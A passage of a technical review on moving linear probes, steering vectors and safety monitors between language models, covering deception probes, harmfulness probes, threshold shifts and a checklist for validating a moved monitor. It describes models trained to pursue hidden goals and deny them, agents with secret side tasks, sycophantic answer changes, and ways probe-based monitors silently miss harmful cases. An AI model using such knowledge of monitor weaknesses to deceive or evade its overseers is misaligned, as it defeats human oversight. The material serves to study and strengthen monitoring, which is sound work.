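Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text through each model and stored the hidden state at the last token, from a layer slightly before the middle. For each pair of models A and B, they looked for a matrix M_AB and a constant b_AB such that

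h_B ≈ M_AB · h_A + b_AB

They fitted this affine map (linear plus a constant) by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in the matrix. They also fitted a map in the opposite direction, M_BA, which is not the inverse of M_AB because both maps are approximate and the two models' hidden states can differ in length.

The Wikipedia texts had no labels for truthfulness or sentiment, so the fitting could not favour either concept.

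### One rule for steering and another for probes

If steering moves model A's state from h_A to h_A + δ, the mapped state in B changes by

M_AB · (h_A + δ) + b_AB − (M_AB · h_A + b_AB) = M_AB · δ

The constant cancels, so a steering direction moves forward through the map from A to B.

To use A's probe w on B, we first convert B's state into a state of A and then score it:

w · h_A ≈ w · (M_BA · h_B + b_BA) = (M_BAᵀ · w) · h_B + w · b_BA

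The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change which texts score higher. The probe for B is therefore M_BAᵀ · w, which uses the transpose of the map from B to A.

If the map is a rotation, both rules give the same vector, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. They give different vectors if the map stretches some axes more than others. Suppose B's hidden states are A's with the first number doubled and the second halved. As a steering direction, (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). As a probe, (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), because the map back to A halves the first number and doubles the second. The two results are about 62 degrees apart.

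| State in A | Score in A with (1, 1) | State in B | Score in B with (0.5, 2) | Score in B with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |

Converting the probe with the probe rule preserves both scores, while converting it with the steering rule puts the two texts in the wrong order. Using the probe rule to convert a steering vector also gives the wrong result. Adding (1, 1) to the first state in A gives (4, 2), which corresponds to (8, 1) in B. Adding the steering rule's vector, (2, 0.5), to the first state in B also gives (8, 1). Adding the probe rule's vector, (0.5, 2), gives (6.5, 2.5), which corresponds to (3.25, 5) in A, so nearly all of the change is in the second number.

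### The best probe is a poor steering direction

Before moving directions between models, Sadeghi and Becker checked whether the direction that reads a concept best in one model also steers it best. For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often lead people to give false answers, with 5,882 reference answers labelled true or false. They computed the directions from half of the questions and tested them on the other half. For sentiment they used 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews.

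They measured steering towards truthfulness by how much the likelihood of the true answer rose relative to that of the likeliest false one. For sentiment, they measured how much more likely positive words became relative to negative words after "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

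The directions came from a single family,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ describes how much hidden states vary among texts with the same label. If λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which such texts vary a lot. If λ is very large, w_λ is simply Δμ.

A made-up example shows why the best direction can differ between the two uses. Suppose a hidden state is (t + n, n), where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and n depends on the topic. If the same topics occur equally often among true and false statements, Δμ is (1, 0). Used as a probe, Δμ gives t + n, which mixes truth with topic, whereas (1, −1) gives t. But adding Δμ to a false statement's state produces the state of a true statement on the same topic, while adding (1, −1) would also change the topic.

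The real models behaved similarly. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the best steering directions were always closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe at first seemed to steer about as well as Δμ, but this result largely disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for reading and steering. In Gemma, Δμ was almost useless as a truthfulness probe (AUROC 0.60) but still steered the model. In a wider check, the same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

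Even within Llama, "the truthfulness direction" could refer to either of two directions, just as Nepali has two candidates for the subject. Anyone who claims that Llama and Qwen have the same truthfulness feature needs to specify which direction they mean.

### How much of each direction's effect survived

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so Sadeghi and Becker calculated the share of the target model's above-chance performance that a transferred probe keeps:

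retention = (AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 0.5)

If the transferred probe scores 0.755 and the target's own probe scores 0.80, retention is (0.755 − 0.5)/(0.80 − 0.5), or 85%. For steering, retention is the effect of the transferred Δμ divided by the effect of the target's own Δμ.

| From and to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
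|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probes kept 81% to 91%, and steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The choice of rule mattered greatly. Llama's truthfulness probe kept 89% in Gemma under the probe rule but only 10% under the steering rule. Gemma's Δμ for truthfulness kept 62% of the steering effect in Llama under the steering rule, but pushed Llama slightly towards false answers under the probe rule.

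Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count retention of at least 80% as strong and below 50% as weak. By these criteria, only one comparison, moving truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, showed a concept that the models share for probing but not for steering. Two sentiment comparisons showed a concept shared for both, and the other nine comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because steering retention fell between 50% and 80%. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the gap between probing and steering as a tendency in these three models.

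The gap is also smaller than the table suggests, because AUROC has a ceiling. If the target's own probe scores 0.96, a transferred probe with 85% retention scores 0.89 and puts 11% of true–false pairs in the wrong order, up from 4%. That is a considerable loss, even though 85% retention sounds high. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison using the distance between the two groups' average scores, relative to the spread within each group. On that scale the probes kept 65% to 79%, and steering did worse in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all six for truthfulness.

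The comparison also depends on which direction the researchers moved. They used the best probe for reading and Δμ for steering. They also tried steering with a direction between the two, and compared it with the target model's own version of that direction. For truthfulness, the transferred direction worked nearly as well as the target's own in three of the six pairs, but only about 40% to 50% as well in the other three.

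Some of the steering loss could come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's hidden states on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews. Also, each of the three models appears in four of the six pairs, so a peculiarity of Gemma, for example, affects most of the table.

A third concept, which they call "unknown", gives clearer evidence of a gap between probing and steering. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, took six answers to each, and trained a probe to predict whether any of the six would be correct. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96%. They then steered each model towards saying "I don't know" and looked at questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly and inconsistently. A transferred Δμ produced only 30% to 79% as many extra abstentions on these questions as the target's own. Steering kept less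 than probing in all six pairs, on either scale.

### A better map can move a probe less well

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), also from November, covers more models but tests only reading from their activations. Alpman and Altun moved probes between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, using rotations fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences.

On TruthfulQA, a transferred difference-in-means probe had an AUROC of 0.82 in Alpman and Altun's first 12 model pairs. This was 86% of the above-chance performance of the target's own difference-in-means probe, but only 74% of that of an ordinary logistic probe trained on the target. The percentage retained therefore depends on how good the target's own probe is. Alpman and Altun also found that about 21 labelled examples from the target model were enough to train a probe as good as the transferred one. They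 recommend transferring a probe only when the original texts are unavailable for retraining.

Ridge regression, a more flexible map than a rotation, predicted the target's hidden states on neutral text better, with an average cosine of 0.71 compared with 0.60. But across all 30 pairs, probes for TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.74 when moved by ridge regression and 0.81 when moved by a rotation. Ridge regression shrinks directions in which the hidden states hardly vary on neutral text, since they contribute little to its error. Some of the information about truthfulness lies in those directions, and a rotation doesn't shrink them.

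A good fit on neutral text is therefore not enough to show that a map will work for a particular concept. Rotations are not always better, though. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the two kinds of map moved truthfulness probes about equally well, and rotations were much worse at moving sentiment probes into Gemma.

### Joining two models of the same family

Model stitching is an older way of using such maps. Researchers run the first layers of one model, map the hidden state into a second model, and run the second model's remaining layers. If the combined model still works, they take this as evidence that the two models represent information similarly.

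Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models from the same family using maps between their hidden states. They trained the maps in both directions together, so that a hidden state sent to the other model and back would be almost unchanged. Joining the lower layers of GPT-2 small to the upper layers of GPT-2 medium gave a prediction error of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. The larger model's upper layers therefore could not make up for what the smaller model's lower layers had missed.

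Chen and colleagues used the same two rules as Sadeghi and Becker. A probe trained on Pythia-70m and moved to Pythia-160m was about as accurate, averaged over eight datasets, as one trained on Pythia-160m directly. For steering, they computed directions that make Gemma 2 answer in another language, then moved them between the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. These results varied much more:

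| Language | Model steered | Own direction | Transferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2B | 81% | 79% |
| Greek | 2B | 85% | 48% |
| Latvian | 2B | 50% | 0% |
| German | 9B | 85% | 83% |
| Greek | 9B | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9B | 9% | 69% |

The percentages are the share of answers in the intended language. Transfer usually worked better for languages that are common on the web, possibly because Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on ordinary web text, which contains little Latvian. The failures may therefore come from the map rather than from a difference between the models. The French result has a different problem, because the larger model's own direction hardly worked and so was a poor standard for judging the transferred one.

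They tested probing and steering on different pairs of models, so they could not compare the two directly. Sadeghi and Becker designed their experiment partly to make that comparison.

Whole SAEs moved less well than single directions. An SAE from the smaller Gemma left 21% of the variation in that model's hidden states unexplained. After Chen and colleagues moved it to the larger Gemma, it left 42% of the variation there unexplained, partly because a moved SAE can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Moved SAEs still made further training more efficient. In the Pythia models, starting from one took 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variation than training from scratch.

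Chen and colleagues also followed individual features. One feature in GPT-2 small helps to switch off a later attention head. When they transferred it to GPT-2 medium, it still did this, but it also strengthened attention elsewhere, and they could not explain why. Studying the feature only in the smaller model would not have revealed this second effect.

Other researchers doubt that stitching is good evidence of similarity. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that image models could work well when joined at layers far apart. They suspected that the map was creating different hidden states that happened to give similar results. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that a stitch can exploit clues that neither model had used before. These objections apply mainly to maps trained to produce the right output.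 Chen and colleagues and Sadeghi and Becker trained their maps to match hidden states, which makes such shortcuts less likely.

But *Model Alignment Search* (2025) raises an objection that is harder to avoid. A map between models can carry information that has no effect on the first model's behaviour, and a transferred probe could depend entirely on that information.

### What the models share when a probe transfers

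Sadeghi and Becker moved a probe without using the target model's labelled hidden states, so their method did not guarantee that the probe would work on that model. Its success is evidence that the two models have corresponding structure, and much better evidence than two separately trained probes could provide.

However, the structure may not be specific to truthfulness. Alpman and Altun found that directions in which texts vary a lot correspond more closely between models than directions in which they vary little. A map that captures these main directions would probably work for probes of many properties. Researchers could test this by moving probes for arbitrary properties, such as whether an answer mentions a place, and checking whether the truthfulness probe transfers any better.

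It is also unclear how much the probes track truth. TruthfulQA labels the answers themselves, and any model that understands an answer may represent whatever makes it look true or false. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that one model's hidden states could be used to detect errors in another model's answers, even when the models came from different families. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) notes that truthfulness probes still often fail on new datasets. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness only on TruthfulQA. If their probes partly detect the style of its false answers, that style detection would transfer between models too, just as the subject probes could have transferred by detecting agents.

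Probes are harder to transfer when their labels describe a model's own behaviour. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. A difference-in-means probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on the target model's own hidden states and 0.71 after transfer. In a subset of the prompts, nearly all of this drop came from the models behaving differently, so even a perfectly transferred probe would have predicted the source model's behaviour instead of the target's. Probes for "unknown" may have transferred better partly because the models agreed more on which questions they could answer.

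The evidence that models differ in how they use a concept is weaker than the evidence that they share a way of reading it. Some steering directions transfer well. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated a direction for each word that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation between two language models, then applied it to the directions for 300 other words. Steering a model with a rotated direction changed the likelihoods of about 2,500 further words in a similar pattern to steering with the model's own direction, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers.

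Directions also transferred to Qwen3-VL, which takes images as well as text. Llama's direction from "dog" to "elephant" made Qwen3-VL report an elephant in a photo of a dog. Across many such pairs and four source models, transferred directions changed the answer 87% of the time, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own. In image classifiers trained without text, transferred directions had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction.

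Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotation on directions already defined by their effects on output, whereas Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on hidden states from neutral text. This may explain much of the difference in how well steering transferred. Producing a particular word is also a simpler effect than preferring true answers, so the success with words does not show that truthfulness would transfer as well.

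A transferred direction can work without resembling the target model's own. When Sadeghi and Becker moved the sentiment Δμ from Llama to Gemma, its cosine with Gemma's Δμ was −0.17, so the two pointed in slightly opposite directions. The transferred direction still had 72% of the steering effect. They suggest that most of Gemma's Δμ is unrelated to sentiment, and that the transferred direction matched the part that is related.

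Across languages, too, a probe's accuracy can fail to predict how well its direction steers a model. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes for 17 languages and applied each to the others. Accuracy fell with the grammatical distance between languages (correlation −0.66), but the effect of steering with another language's direction did not follow the same pattern. Some of the fall in accuracy may be due to weaker probes, since those for the more unusual languages were also less accurate on their own language.

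Saying that two models have "the same feature" can therefore be a reasonable description of how their hidden states can be read, but a bad guide to what happens when someone changes those states. Even a monitor that only reads hidden states needs separate tests of its alarm threshold and its performance on deceptive text. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment could be repeated with maps fitted on unlabelled questions and answers like those in TruthfulQA. If steering then transferred as well as probing, the gap would have come from the original maps. Otherwise, the case that the models use truthfulness differently would be much stronger.

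## Moving safety monitors and safety steering to another model

A company that replaces one model with another may want to move its old safety monitors to the new model rather than retrain them. Retraining takes labelled examples of deception or harmful requests, which the company may have deleted or may not be allowed to share. A moved monitor will work only if the new model's hidden states contain the information it needs, the map between the models preserves that information, the alarm threshold suits the new scores, and the label covers the same cases in both models. For deception, the last condition may be the hardest to meet.

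### What counts as deception

Researchers define deception in several ways. The definitions agree about an ordinary lie but not about other cases:

| Case | The text is false | The model believes it is false | The model means to mislead the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| It denies breaking a rule that it knows it broke | yes | yes | yes |
| It writes a lying villain's lines for a story | yes | yes | no |
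| It gets a date wrong | yes | no | no |
| It hides a problem behind true statements | no | no | yes |

Suppose we train probes only on ordinary lies and on honest, correct answers. All three definitions fit this data equally well. The probe for model A might detect false text and so flag honest mistakes, while the probe for model B might detect when the model is playing a part and so flag fiction. Both could score 100% on the training data, just as two subject probes could match on every A and O but differ on S.

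*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of intent by trying to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes are false, whether or not they are. Honest mistakes therefore don't count. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief: something earlier in the conversation clearly established the fact, the model gives that answer when nothing pushes it towards another, or its training instilled the belief.

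Labels based on facts established in the conversation hold for any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore built most of their 163,016 training transcripts around such facts and used the same transcripts for nine models. But they trained new probes for each model, so they transferred only the dataset.

Other labels depend on which model produced the text, so they cannot be reused when the text is given to another model. In one test, two versions of Qwen3.6-27B denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue that goal, so the same denial was a lie only when that version gave it. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

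The label can even be uncertain within one model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another version to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users, but a probe that simply failed in those conversations would give the same result.

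### One deception probe on ten datasets

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how far a single deception probe generalises within Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, gave it true statements, and trained a probe to predict from the hidden states which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on how the statement ended.

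On ten datasets of Gemma's own honest and deceptive answers, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, with a range of 0.37 to 0.98. It did best when Gemma had explicit instructions to lie, and worst on a dataset in which a role or some other pressure gave Gemma a reason to lie about facts it knew. On that dataset the probe did worse than guessing, because it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

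In one example, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about a software problem before two crashes. Gemma truthfully answers yes, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe is triggered when the model departs from what its role calls for. The same probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

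They then wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Choosing the best of the 16 resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.80. This average is somewhat inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the results. But when they chose the best probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Probes trained on examples from a dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but the generic probe was trained to detect the wrong thing.

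The scores of the 16 probes fell into four groups. Probes trained on harmless behaviours, including role-play, jokes and honest ignorance, formed a fifth group. So Gemma's hidden states can separate role-play and ignorance from lying, even though the generic probe did not. Natarajan and colleagues did not repeat the grouping on a second model. If another model grouped bluffing with role-play, a bluffing probe from Gemma could raise false alarms on fiction in that model. A test with only lies and honest answers would not reveal this problem.

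### Harmfulness probes on unfamiliar models

Harmful content is easier to define consistently across models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) had each model answer prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets. They counted an answer as unsafe if a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, flagged it.

They moved probes without fitting a map. Instead, they describe a hidden state u by its angle to the hidden states v₁, v₂ and so on that the same model produces for 600 fixed texts, called anchors:

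angle = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

This calculation joins the hidden states from all layers into one long list. Every model, whatever its size, then yields 600 numbers per text, and each number corresponds to the same anchor text across models. A probe trained on these numbers from one model can be used on those from another.

Six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families took turns as the new model. For each one, Bakker and Louizos picked the probe that had transferred best among the other five. They then tried three models from other families:

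| Model and probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The six models, own probe | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| The six models, moved probe | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B, moved probe | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B, moved probe | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, moved probe | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The numbers are AUROCs. Those for Gemma and GPT-OSS are much lower, so success across related models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. However, the newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1% to 5% of the BeaverTails prompts. A test set of 200 prompts would contain only two to ten unsafe answers, so the BeaverTails results for these models are very noisy. This problem will get worse as models become safer, because they will produce fewer unsafe answers for testing a monitor.

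A result on math problems shows more clearly that the transfer itself can fail. Bakker and Louizos moved probes that predict, early in a solution, whether the final answer will be correct. On GPT-OSS, the moved probe had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself had 0.79, so the information was present in the model.

Alpman and Altun moved probes by rotation and had better results with harmful requests. They trained difference-in-means probes on one set of harmful and harmless requests and tested them on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe ones that look similar, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The moved probes had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the target models' own probes. Bakker and Louizos's method did much worse on the same task, so the method, as well as the models, may have contributed to the weak results on unfamiliar families.

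### Why a good AUROC can hide a bad monitor

AUROC measures only whether harmful conversations score higher than harmless ones. A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. An affine map adds a constant to every score, which keeps them in the same order but changes how many exceed the threshold.

Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The scores of the harmless ones follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The harmful ones follow a similar curve with an average of 3.61, so the monitor catches 90 of them. Now we move the probe to a new model and keep the threshold, but every score shifts by 0.68:

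| | Old model | Scores shift up | Scores shift down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 0.13% |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1,300 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 98 | 73 |

With the upward shift, reviewers have to read about 510 alarms to find one harmful conversation, instead of about 110. The downward shift may be more dangerous because the team would see far fewer false alarms and might think the monitor had improved, although it now misses 27 harmful conversations instead of 10.

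Such shifts happen in practice, and changing the model is only one cause. Alpman and Altun set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset. On the safe prompts in XSTest, a different dataset, the moved probes raised false alarms 31% of the time. The target models' own probes did so 27% of the time, so most of the increase came from the change in prompts. A company that kept the same model but got a new kind of customer would have much the same problem.

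They then reset the threshold using half of XSTest's safe prompts and tested it on the rest. The false-alarm rate returned to about 5%, as it should for any score, even a random one. What matters is how many unsafe requests the probe still catches at that rate:

| Probe | Unsafe requests caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Target's own difference-in-means probe | 86% |
| Moved difference-in-means probe | 81% |
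| Moved logistic probe | 51% |
| Bakker and Louizos's method, difference in means | 41% |
| Bakker and Louizos's method, logistic probe | 6% |

The moved logistic probe had an AUROC of about 0.9 but missed half of the unsafe requests. The two moved probes differed by less than 0.1 in AUROC, but by 30 percentage points in the share of unsafe requests they caught.

Even a 5% false positive rate is too high for a service with a million conversations, and few studies test the thresholds such a service would need. Hollinsworth and colleagues report results at 1%. Their probes monitored AI agents that had secret instructions to pursue a second task alongside the user's. On the largest Qwen model they tested, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a monitor that used another model, Kimi K3, to read the transcript. But they set each threshold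 on the same harmless steps they used for the test, so we can't tell from this result how well a threshold would work on other data. They note that false positives may be a challenge in real use.

### A safety direction from a language model to image generators

Developers can also try to move safety steering. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, computed a safety direction in a language model and used it to make image generators produce fewer violent or sexual images. They started from 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ in one unsafe detail. In one pair, the first prompt describes a man lying still on a city sidewalk at night, and the second describes a bloodied corpse there. The safety direction v is the difference in means between the safe and unsafe versions.

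They fitted the map T on 27,000 harmless texts, so the method needs no unsafe data from the image generator. A map fitted in this way may stretch or shrink the direction, so they keep only where it points and set its length separately:

v_new = β · ‖v‖ · T(v) / ‖T(v)‖

Here β is the typical length of the new model's hidden states divided by that of the old model's, measured on the harmless texts after subtracting each model's average hidden state. The method then adds a multiple of v_new to the hidden states of the generator's text encoder, the part that processes the prompt. The direction therefore moves from one text model to another, which is a smaller change than moving it from language to images. In two of the four generators, the text encoder is itself a Qwen language model.

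The table shows the share of images that at least one of two automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, across 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. The moved directions come from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Steering | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31% | 29% | 38% | 30% |
| random vector | 28% | 30% | 22% | 17% |
| generator's own direction | 9% | 10% | 16% | 9% |
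| moved by ridge regression | 11% | 12% | 17% | 11% |
| moved by rotation | 4% | 4% | 9% | 0.2% |

The moved directions worked about as well as the generators' own directions, or better. But the random vector also had a large effect on two generators, achieving about three quarters of ridge regression's reduction on Qwen-Image and about two thirds on Z-Image-Turbo. Without this control, we would have credited the whole reduction to a shared representation of safety.

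The random vector seems to have worked partly by degrading the images. On Qwen-Image, it lowered a score for how well images match their prompts from 0.332 to 0.279. The direction moved by ridge regression lowered the score only to 0.319, so its effect was more specific. On Z-Image-Turbo, the rotation removed nearly all unsafe images, but the match score fell from 0.319 to 0.249, lower than with the random vector.

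The best evidence comes from Flux1-Schnell, where the random vector did almost nothing. The rotated direction left fewer than half as many unsafe images as the generator's own direction, with about the same match score (0.308 and 0.306). Moved steering worked here, and the result is stronger than what Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness. Removing blood from a picture may be an easier change than making a model prefer true answers.

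### Copying a vector without a map

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, moved a safety vector with no map at all. They compute the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, using 50 pairs, and build the result permanently into the model's weights. Each matrix W that writes to the hidden state becomes

W + α · s · mᵀ

where s is the safety vector scaled to length 1, m is the average row of W, and α sets the strength. This is meant to push the hidden state towards refusal.

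Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have hidden states of the same length, so the researchers could copy each model's vector directly into the other. They tested the results on several sets of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the share of prompts in two of these sets, DAN and WildJailbreak, that still got a harmful answer:

| | 14B, DAN | 14B, WildJailbreak | 32B, DAN | 32B, WildJailbreak |
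|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged model | 32% | 81% | 42% | 83% |
| own vector | 5% | 44% | 22% | 73% |
| other model's vector | 5% | 35% | 29% | 77% |

The smaller model did at least as well with the larger model's vector as with its own. This is surprising because probes copied between separately trained models tend to perform no better than chance, as Bakker and Louizos found again for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

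Shared ancestry could explain the difference. If the developers had started one Qwen model from parts of the other, or both from related weights, the axes might still roughly correspond. In a clearer case of shared ancestry, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's harmfulness probe unchanged to its distilled successors. It reports that the probe transfers even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts has rotated.

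Another possibility is that a push in almost any direction makes these models refuse more. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report a random-vector control for the copied vectors, and the results for the image generators show why one matters. The models' scores on general tests fell by about two points at most, so the copied vectors did little general damage. But the comparison doesn't include how often the models then refused harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe in the table above.

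Calculating the cosine between the two models' own safety vectors would help to decide between these explanations. Two unrelated directions in 5,120 dimensions, the size of these hidden states, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3, say, would therefore mean that the models' axes clearly correspond to some extent. If the cosine were near zero and the copied vector still worked, it would have to work for some other reason.

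Even a known common ancestor does not guarantee that steering survives. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning, with one vector for each layer, and swapped them between versions of the same model. The instruct version is trained to follow instructions and the math version to do mathematics. They divided the improvement from another version's vectors by the improvement from the model's own:

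| Model steered | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B math | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B math | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1 | 0.28 | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.74 | 1 | n/a |

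Half of the 14 swaps kept less than about a third of the improvement, and one made the model worse. In all three families, the base model's vectors worked better in the instruct version than the instruct version's vectors did in the base model.

Some of what transferred may have little to do with reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about 75% of the vector's improvement. An effect like this could easily help a related model even if the two models shared no feature for reasoning. Similarly, a safety vector could work by making answers begin with "I'm sorry".

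### Validating a monitor on the new model

A team that wants to rely on a moved monitor could check it in five steps:

1. Write down the definition before looking at any scores. For deception, it should cover fiction, honest mistakes and misleading statements that are true. Otherwise people will tend to settle each case in whichever way suits the probe.
2. Test the disputed cases on the new model and report them separately. Some labels have to come from the new model itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask a question ten times and keep it only if the model always gives the same answer. They then add a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches, it is probably stating something it doesn't believe. Questions that it always gets wrong without a hint could supply the honest mistakes.
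3. Reset the threshold on harmless conversations with the new model, drawn from the traffic it will really handle. This takes a large sample. With 1,000 conversations, a threshold that seems to give 1% false alarms could really give anything from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 100,000, the range is about 0.94% to 1.06%. Then measure the share of harmful conversations the monitor catches at that threshold.
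4. Train a probe on the new model and compare the two at the same false-alarm rate. If only the moved probe does badly, the transfer is at fault, as with GPT-OSS and mathematics. If both do badly, moving the probe was not the main problem. This step can be cheap. On XSTest, Alpman and Altun needed at most four labelled examples from the new model to train a probe as good as the moved one.
5. Intervene. For a monitor, this could mean removing the model's reason to lie while leaving the rest of the conversation alone, and checking that the score falls. For steering, it means comparing the moved direction with the new model's own and with several random vectors of the same length, and counting refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

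The fourth step will often make the moved probe unnecessary, because a team with enough labelled examples to validate a monitor usually has enough to train one. Retraining also avoids errors from the map, although the team still has to check that the labels apply to the new model. A moved probe is most useful as a stopgap in the first days after a model changes, or when another company holds the data.

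Passing all five checks would not justify relying on the monitor alone, since it could still miss kinds of harm that nobody thought to include. Anthropic's interpretability team has full access to the company's own models, yet it wrote in December 2026 that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, although they already form the basis of monitors it runs in production.
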